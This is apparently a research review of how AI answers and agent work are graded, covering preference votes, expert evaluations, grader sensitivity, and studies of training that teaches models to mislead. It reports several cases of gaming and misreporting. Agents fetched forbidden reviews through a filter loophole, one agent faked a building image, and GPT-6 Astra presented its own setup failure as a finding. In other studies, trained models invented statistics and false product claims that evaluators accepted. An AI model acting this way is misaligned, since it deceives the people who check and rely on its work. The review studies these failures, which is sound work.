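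Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could take either side of a question or call it debatable. They mostly chose the neutral option on matters of taste, controversies and unsolved questions. But in an initial test that didn't mention neutrality, GPT-4o often picked a side.

When the same models judged two short arguments for opposite positions, they could declare a tie, but on matters of taste their share of neutral verdicts was 72 to 96 percentage points lower than when they answered the questions themselves. They rated the arguments equally more often when they scored them one at a time, but on matters of taste they were still much less neutral than when answering. Transcripts suggest that the judges gave more weight to how well an argument was written and reasoned than to the position it supported.

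This shows that a model can be neutral in one role and partisan in another. The experiment didn't test whether judges dislike neutral answers, because both arguments in each comparison defended a position. The judges were also models, so the results don't measure what people prefer.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined collections of human preferences that developers use in training and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Arena's results on tone are consistent with this but are less direct evidence, because an answer's tone is separate from whether it commits to a position. For example, "Both are wonderful choices, and you'll thrive either way!" is very positive but doesn't commit to either choice, while "Take the second job" is neutral in tone and fully committed.

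People may therefore dislike "I'm not sure" and still enjoy a confident summary of both sides. Such a summary resembles Forer's personality sketch, which made general statements without expressing doubt. A direct test would ask readers to choose between a committed and a non-committal answer to the same question, matched for length, tone and factual content. Without such a test, the claim that AI wins votes by being evasive remains a guess.

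### When a preference is the right measure

For questions of taste, the asker's preference is close to what "better" means. If someone asks for a funny birthday poem and laughs at the result, a complaint that the poem is objectively poor is irrelevant. The gap between expert and lay readers doesn't make either group wrong, but it matters whom the writing is for. Experts are a good guide for a publisher looking for a literary novel, but a person writing to an aunt has good reason to ignore them.

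Comforting replies are harder to evaluate. They succeed partly by making the person feel understood, which preferences can measure. But participants in the compassion experiments judged replies to someone else's troubles. A distressed person might react differently, and might also change their mind a month later about a reply that agreed with everything they said. Outsiders' judgments that a reply is compassionate are therefore useful but indirect evidence that it helps.

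Preference votes are a poor substitute for checking facts. People usually ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, so voters often can't tell when a confidently stated date is wrong. In experiments, raters have accepted known errors. Votes on software are somewhat better evidence than votes on history, because users can sometimes run the code before choosing, though code that runs may still contain a fault that appears only later.

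Many requests involve both values and facts. Advice about changing careers involves the asker's values, but it may also include claims about salaries, qualifications and visa rules. Voters judge the whole reply with a single vote, so a warm, well-organized reply can win even if it gets a visa rule wrong. Fewer than one in five of the test questions that Malaviya and colleagues sorted were subjective, so most votes on similar questions probably involve facts that need checking.

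## Experts grading long, open-ended work

Voters on a chatbot site can decide in seconds, often on subjects they know little about. Specialists who study AI work closely are mostly more critical, with one large exception. They usually judge the work against what a professional produced or would have to produce, so their judgments are mainly evidence of how AI compares with human experts.

### Unpublished research questions

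The "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between verifiable and open-ended tasks rests partly on an experiment from the summer of 2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call their method a shadow evaluation. It has four steps:

1. The researchers find a good paper that its authors have not yet made public.
2. The authors write out the paper's main question without hinting at promising approaches.
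3. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and search the web by itself, works on the question for several days and writes its own paper.
4. The authors grade that paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

Because the findings are unpublished, the agent can't have memorized them and can't look them up. The graders have also spent months on the question, while ordinary conference reviewers may know little about it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

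Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model saw before. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The graders gave these scores:

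| Criterion | Personas | Data shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and a 1 means "strong reject". But the agents did all the engineering with almost no help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The literature review impressed both graders, and both thought the agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own early ideas. The agents also gave up their more attractive claims when experiments contradicted those claims, rather than faking good results.

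The core team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology. They identified five failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the negative results as findings.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
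- They did not start again when an approach failed. The data-shift agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no fundamentally new one in the days that remained.
- They used their resources badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS rejects papers over nine pages without review.

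The first three combined in the data-shift paper. A few signals from inside the model failed to reveal a shift, and the agent concluded that no such signal could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "huge leap".

The last two failures have little to do with open questions, since a program can check a budget or a page count. The graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to conclusions that the evidence didn't support, so fixing those two failures would not have saved the papers. The study's coauthors disagree about the underlying cause, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others thinking the agents became locked into early conclusions.

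To test whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset with shifts in it. But its experiments were again too small, it made no new contribution, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

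### How far the rejections can be trusted

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question, and some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The agents' own AI reviewer, which had no stake in the result, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, which suggests that the graders weren't simply being unfair. However, both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether that reviewer would have accepted a good one.

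The comparison with people was also unequal, because the original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since the agents left hours and money unused. That seems reasonable, but no human researcher tried the same question in six days, so we don't know how well a good one would have scored.

Cong Lu, one of the creators of an automated research system called AI Scientist, thinks the agents needed tighter software around the model, and that this would easily fix some of the problems. His criticism appears in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. Blind reviewers for a conference workshop had earlier scored one of three AI Scientist papers above the acceptance threshold. That result doesn't contradict the shadow evaluations, because the system and the questions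 were different, but it suggests that the verdict on AI research depends on who is judging and what standard they apply.

Stronger models have also come out since these runs, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with some of them, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The research group Epoch AI has run a separate test of AI research called InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" based on the test's early evidence.

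### Conclusions from medical studies

Some open-ended questions already have an expert answer that researchers can use as a reference. In a systematic review, specialists collect the studies on a medical question, judge how reliable they are and write a conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned more than 9,000 reviews from the respected Cochrane database into questions. They tested whether AI agents could reach the same conclusions by searching the web for studies. An agent could write its one-paragraph reply in many ways, but a grader can check the facts against the review.

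A language model splits the reply into single facts and marks whether the review supports each one, contradicts it or does neither. This gives two scores:

precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

recall = share of the facts in the experts' conclusion that the reply covers

Suppose a reply contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Its precision is the share of facts supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the reply covers three of the eight facts in the experts' conclusion, its recall is 0.375. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.44 here.

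An agent with web access could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. Agents looked for the reviews even when their instructions forbade it. In the clean-room condition, a filter therefore removes pages from the Cochrane database, search results whose titles include "Cochrane" or the review's title, and results published after the review. The filter had to be repaired at least once, after DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a document number it had memorized to fetch a review through another database.

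The main test used 268 reviews that came out after the models' training data ended. These are average scores for four of the eight systems, with the open web first and the clean room second:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.63 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.51 → 0.34 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.59 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.43 → 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 → 0.29 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.34 → 0.30 |
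| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.33 | 0.38 → 0.30 |

The F1 figures are averages over questions, so they can't be calculated from the other two columns. The best system lost a third of its F1 score in the clean room, so much of its apparent skill came from finding the experts' answer. Newer models do better but still miss a lot. In the clean room, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.41, and no model scored above 0.49 on any of the three measures.

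Depending on the system, 45 to 84 percent of replies contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. The share of false statements is much lower, since a reply can contain dozens of statements. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, contradicted the review in 51 percent of its replies even though it was allowed to look up the review.

Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs closely and found that in 18 the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence. Some agents presented very uncertain findings as solid, and others made up the size of an effect. In only six logs did the agent have trouble finding or choosing sources. The replies were also often too broad and lacked details about particular outcomes. This lowers recall, because a reply that says only that a treatment "may help" leaves out what the experts considered necessary, even though a less exact statement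 is usually less likely to be wrong.

These scores are hard to compare with human ability. The experts' own conclusions score 0.95 when submitted as answers, but a second team of experts would probably choose and word its facts differently and score lower, though nobody measured how much lower. A true statement that the review doesn't mention also counts against precision. When judging precision, the two doctors who checked the grading gave the same label to only 69 percent of the facts, a kappa of 0.52. The model judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

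### Ordinary professional work

Experts rate AI much more favourably in *GDPval* (2025), a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6 percent, and GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent (TechRadar, *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*). In later results, the top model scored roughly 74 percent.

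This is the best evidence that AI can do long, open-ended work as well as specialists, because a legal memo or a sales plan can take many acceptable forms and the judges knew the field. But counting ties in the AI's favour makes 50 percent a little easier to reach than true parity. Each task also comes as a single request with the relevant files attached, so someone has already decided what needs doing. And a comparison shows only which piece is better, so the winner may still need correcting before anyone can use it.

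Newer models don't always do better on such tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation of the test and rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual rating scale, GPT-6 Astra would therefore win about 44 percent of comparisons with the older model. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have rated lower because it did less work.

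AI does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects such as architectural designs, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index first appeared. In the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5 and 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8.

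Two tests with open-ended tasks and similar standards gave scores of about 74 and 16 percent, so openness can't account for the difference. The tests used different models, but the kind of work probably matters more, since many freelance projects require specialized design software. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building. The picture would have impressed someone who looked at nothing else, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was still flawed.

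Epoch AI has tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Their work met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

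Unlike the other tests in this section, Epoch's lets us compare the same models on clear and open-ended tasks from the same employer. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or learning from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a chart despite receiving many samples of Epoch's graphic style, while a staff designer made a simple one. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 11 tasks at one organization. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, which made the set harder.

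The next models did not change the overall verdict. OpenAI advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested those two models and four others on its work tasks, and that none met its standard for employees. An advertisement is weak evidence, but Epoch's standard is also stricter than a comparison with one professional's work, since that work may have faults.

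### Missing what matters most

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, complains that models offer "5 plausible answers" and miss the crucial factor. Such a response may contain no errors and could impress a beginner, but an expert would notice that it doesn't show which of the five matters.

Something similar happened in the shadow evaluations. The agents' AI reviewer mentioned the flaws that the human graders considered most serious, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints as about equally important, and pointing out the serious ones made little difference.

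Sometimes an answer omits the crucial point. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a tax question from Anna, who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to complete the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, because owners must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. That deadline was seven months after her later date, which makes the omission less serious. Surge AI also sells training and testing services to AI developers, and a single case doesn't show how often such omissions happen. Still, it is a good example of a precise question that a model answered correctly but a careful adviser would have answered better.

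GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment at Epoch. It set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even if every number in such a report were accurate, a reader would still draw a false conclusion.

### Difficulty, length and openness

AI's record in mathematics looks very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model also set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, with a version for the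 proof checker Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

How hard people find a task therefore explains little of the gap, since a competent designer can make an uncluttered chart, while nobody had managed to prove the conjecture. The proof also makes it hard to argue that AI fails at open research because it can't come up with anything new.

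Length probably explains more. Suppose a project has 20 parts that all need to be right, and a model gets each part right 95 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it gets the whole project right only 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), even though a single question of the same kind would look easy. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to forget its instructions, as both agents did in the shadow evaluations.

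But length alone doesn't make AI fail. Kirgis and colleagues mention a long automated search for faster ways to train a small language model, in which agents beat the human record they were compared with. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. AI can also do badly on short tasks. The health questions needed only a one-paragraph answer, and GPT-5.1 used its search tools about 14 times per question, yet its conclusions left out most of what the experts had written.

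When a program can check results, an AI system can succeed by making many attempts, even if most of them fail. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a program can pick it out. If 1 percent of 300 research papers are good, experts would have to read all of them to find the good ones. The public hears about the proof that worked, while each shadow evaluation graded the one paper that the agent submitted. This difference in selection may explain some of the contrast between mathematics and open research.

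Agents can also fail when they have a way of recognizing failure. Those in the shadow evaluations kept receiving negative reviews, many of them accurate, but didn't change course. They had trouble deciding which criticism mattered and what to try next. The models Epoch tested also struggled most where a task required judgment. No study in this section varied difficulty, length and openness separately, but unclear standards for a good result seem to explain more of the failures than difficulty does, and length makes the problem worse. GDPval fits this explanation because its tasks specify what to produce, although they allow many good answers.

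## Tests of the graders: how often fluent wrong answers pass

High ratings for open-ended answers are only as reliable as the people or models that give them. Researchers test these graders by giving them a mixture of right and wrong answers without telling them which are wrong.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of right answers that the grader passes. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong. A grader who catches 18 of them and passes 63 of the 70 right answers has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The other 12 wrong answers are false acceptances, so the false acceptance rate is 40 percent, which is always 100 percent minus the sensitivity. A grader who passed all 100 answers without reading them would be right 70 percent of the time, with a specificity of 100 percent and a sensitivity of zero.

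If we take the human verdicts as correct, the model judge in *Beyond Case Law*, the study of questions about statutes, had a sensitivity of 97 percent: wrong answers made up 28.0 percent of the total, and it caught 27.1 of those 28.0 points. Its specificity was 85 percent, since it passed 61.2 of the 72.0 percent that were right. The judge had an answer key, and graders without one usually miss far more wrong answers.

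### The Doctor Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment on whether an audience notices when a speaker has nothing to say. They introduced an actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The actor knew nothing about the subject, and they had coached him to use double talk, invented words and non sequiturs. According to the magazine Significance, the psychiatrists and psychologists in the audience asked many questions, gave him excellent marks for satisfaction and suspected nothing. According to a blog post, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, there were three audiences with a total of 55 people, most of them educators.

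Like Forer's study of personality sketches, the experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a sound lecture would have got higher marks. The audience also knew little game theory and was rating a lecturer rather than looking for mistakes.

### Confident wording

Later experiments varied the style of an answer and checked its facts separately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

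The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts had more. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also correlated (0.68), though this doesn't show which caused which. The shift in error-spotting is better evidence that tone misleads graders, because the hidden instructions changed the tone on purpose.

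Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors had little effect on overall quality ratings, while a refusal to answer had the largest effect of any fault. Raters who faulted an answer for one reason also tended to find other faults in it. When the researchers substituted answers to a completely different question, crowdworkers marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question.

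In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell which answers came from AI. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and said they would probably follow the advice. Participants gave ratings instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the study can't provide a sensitivity figure, but it suggests that lay readers' sensitivity to medical mistakes is low.

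### Training on approval

If graders miss persuasive errors, training a model on their approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), might teach it to make more such errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks that had answer keys.

In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after approval training.

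For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one copy of the model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The figures are percentages before and after training.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
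|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After training, graders' approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of wrong programs that graders caught fell from 70.4 to 52.1 percent. On the reading task, more than half of one group of verdicts were wrong.

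Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Nor do a few gullible people, because most evaluators got worse, with the share ranging from 71 percent in one reading condition to 90 percent in programming.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, the models sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending another. After training, their arguments were more consistent and the evidence they invented was more convincing. In one case, a model made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained models' wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead,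 the models misled people much less often.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the reading experiment may have produced much of its effect. They found in the code that the training process had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but could not tell whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

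Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed around 50. The model no longer raised its reward by sacrificing accuracy. This is a serious objection, but they repeated only the version trained on general preferences and did not repeat the human study.

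*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who stand by their claim. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That seems a reasonable way to imitate a hurried voter, but it is a poor guide to training in which graders can check the source.

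The programming result is less affected. About 30 percent of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. However, Wen's team chose a reward that was easy to exploit, so the experiment shows that optimizing for a weak check can produce programs that fool people who use similar checks. It is weaker evidence about approval training with careful graders.

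The dispute also doesn't affect the finding that evaluators often failed to notice wrong answers, whatever made the arguments persuasive. Even before approval training, they accepted between 30 and 47 percent of the wrong answers. These rates don't carry over to other settings, because the answers came from small models that are now old and evaluators on the reading task had only three minutes.

### Weasel words and empty rhetoric

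A separate experiment supports the idea that training on satisfaction can make models less truthful, and it measures vague language directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit is speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. They distinguish four main forms:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance, such as praising a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
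- Weasel words are qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "may help in some cases".
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

In the main test, an AI assistant helped a shopper choose between three products. The shopper could see only the prices and asked about one feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked it, or no information either way. Before training for user satisfaction, Llama-3-8b said that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases where it did not. After the training, it did so in 67.9 percent. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. More than 80 percent of the trained model's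 replies got a perfect satisfaction score.

In the shopping test, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8 percent, weasel words by 26.8 percent, and paltering and unverified claims by more than 55 percent each. On two other sets of questions, the increases were about 4 to 10 percent.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each form harmed the shopper's final choice. After training, paltering lowered the value of the outcome by 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.49 before. Unverified claims lowered it by 0.53. Weasel words did slight harm before training (0.15) and none afterwards, and empty rhetoric did no significant harm at either point. The damage came mainly from specific statements that were misleading or unsupported.

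Vague language was also common on political questions, where weasel words were the most frequent form in all five models tested. They appeared in 36 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to questions about political opinions and 83 percent of GPT-4o mini's. These rates depend on labels applied by a model judge, o3-mini, and people barely agreed with each other on those labels, with agreement of only 0.03 to 0.18 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. Some readers may consider a reply labeled as weasel words a fair summary of a disputed question.

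### Planted errors and model judges

To test model judges, researchers take a sound answer, add one known error and see whether the score drops. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark of this kind, called FBI, model judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

Farrow and colleagues ran a newer version with medical answers written by o3. Another model added a single error from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed warning about a drug or an invented study. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at a sample of 117 pairs, and about 80 percent of their reviews said that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A model judge then graded both versions against the rubric that came with the question. The researchers summarized the results as:

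discrimination = (share of pairs where the original scores higher) + ½ × (share of ties)

A perfect grader gets 1, and one that can't tell the versions apart gets 0.5. If the original won 40 percent of the pairs, tied 40 percent and lost 20 percent, discrimination would be 0.6.

On HealthBench, a clinical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the actual figure was 0.599. On HealthBench Professional, which averages about two rubric items per question instead of 11, it was close to chance. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks tested. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. Ties were still the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 replaced the judge, so a weak judge wasn't the main problem. The rubrics mostly did not mention the fact altered by the error.

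In a related test with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues found that the judge's ability made a large difference with a generic rubric and a smaller one when the rubric listed specific facts. Removing the fact-checking items from the specific rubrics increased ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6 to 39 percent.

Letting a judge search for evidence helps it catch more errors, but may also make it flag more correct answers. Farrow and colleagues used web search to check each claim in 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally. The checker selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7 percent of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5 percent of those, so it caught about 78 percent of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3 percent of the original answers. If those originals were all correct, its specificity (the share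 of correct answers it passed) was only about 45 percent. The true figure could be higher, because nobody had checked all the originals and some probably contained real errors.

A judge that rejects many examples will catch many errors by default. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best detection rate of three judges for faulty reasoning, partly because it rejected examples readily, including 29.6 percent of the sound ones. The more selective o4-mini was the best judge overall.

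### Errors in mathematics

Masked errors also occur on precise questions. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of the working in each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems, leaving the final answer correct. They then asked three model judges to check the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

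| Judge | Original solution | One wrong number in the working |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6 | 98 | 98 |
| R1-distill | 90 | 92 |

The judges accepted 90 to 98 percent of the sound solutions (specificity) but rejected only 2 to 8 percent of the faulty ones (sensitivity). They rejected faulty solutions no more often than sound ones. Their only task was to decide whether the reasoning was sound, so missing even a single wrong digit in a long solution with the right result counts as a failure.

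V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected solutions much more often when the final answer was wrong. But they became more lenient again when Taşaltı and colleagues replaced the correct number with the same wrong one throughout the solution, so that the working supported the wrong answer. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers too. Consistency made a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for the people in Wen's reading task.

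An error in the question can affect grading even more. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra problem that asked solvers to prove a false statement. Human graders gave the supposed proofs 0, noting that the solver had not realized the statement was wrong. Nearly every leading model judge gave them 0.9 out of 1, even when the proof relied on invented algebraic properties. In another problem with a false premise, solvers who pointed out the mistake lost marks. One judge called a student's insight superior to the problem statement but deducted marks because the question probably called for a proof.

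### Do newer judges do better?

The best recent results come from tests that give the judge the evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on an internet standard that a later document has replaced. Given both documents, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 faults (96 percent), Gemini 43 (90 percent) and Claude 37 (77 percent). Neither Claude nor Gemini wrongly called any of the 48 up-to-date answers outdated.

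Those figures depend on counting only complaints about the right problem. Claude raised some objection to 19 of the 48 good answers and Gemini to 22, so if any objection counted, their specificity would fall to 60 and 54 percent. Counting any objection can also overstate how well a judge detects faults. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for just 11.

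*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap judges gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive judges when all of them had a rubric based on the official answers. Without the rubric, the judges gave inflated scores and disagreed more.

Newer judges can be very good at finding faults visible in the text and still be misled by references they don't look up. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that judges that write out their verdicts detected 95 to 98 percent of the logical fallacies researchers had inserted into answers. But adding fake citations changed about 30 percent of their verdicts, including those of Claude Opus when it reasoned first. Rewriting the better answer in a different emotional tone changed at least 40 percent. It is harder to say whether newer judges are better than older ones at finding factual errors without help, because the experiments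 used different errors and questions.

### Nonsense questions that sound expert

Some models accept meaningless questions, much as the Doctor Fox audience accepted a meaningless lecture. *BullshitBench v2* (2026), a benchmark by Peter Gostev, consists of 100 questions that use professional vocabulary but make no sense. An invented example of this kind of question is "What tensile strength should our quarterly marketing budget have?" A good reply points out that budgets have no tensile strength instead of recommending a figure.

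Results vary widely between models. GPT-5.5's chat version clearly objected to 34 of the questions, partly challenged another 39, and answered the other 27 as if they made sense. Three model judges score each reply, and Arena reports that they agree on the outcome about 80 percent of the time.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that it rewards blunt refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense. A model that noticed the problem but tried to work out what the user meant could lose marks. The scores are therefore better evidence of how models respond to nonsense than of whether they recognize it. The benchmark tests models as answerers rather than graders, but *QEDBENCH* shows that models can also accept a false premise when grading. *AbstentionBench* covers a wider range, with 20 collections of questions that are unanswerable, underspecified, subjective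 or based on false premises, and reports that reasoning models often try to answer questions that have no answer.

### Graders often penalize hedging

Cautious answers usually don't get high ratings, which suggests that graders don't simply reward vagueness. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings, although they contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones. Some of that penalty was deserved, because the instruction to sound cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, and a refusal doesn't help someone who wants a product description.

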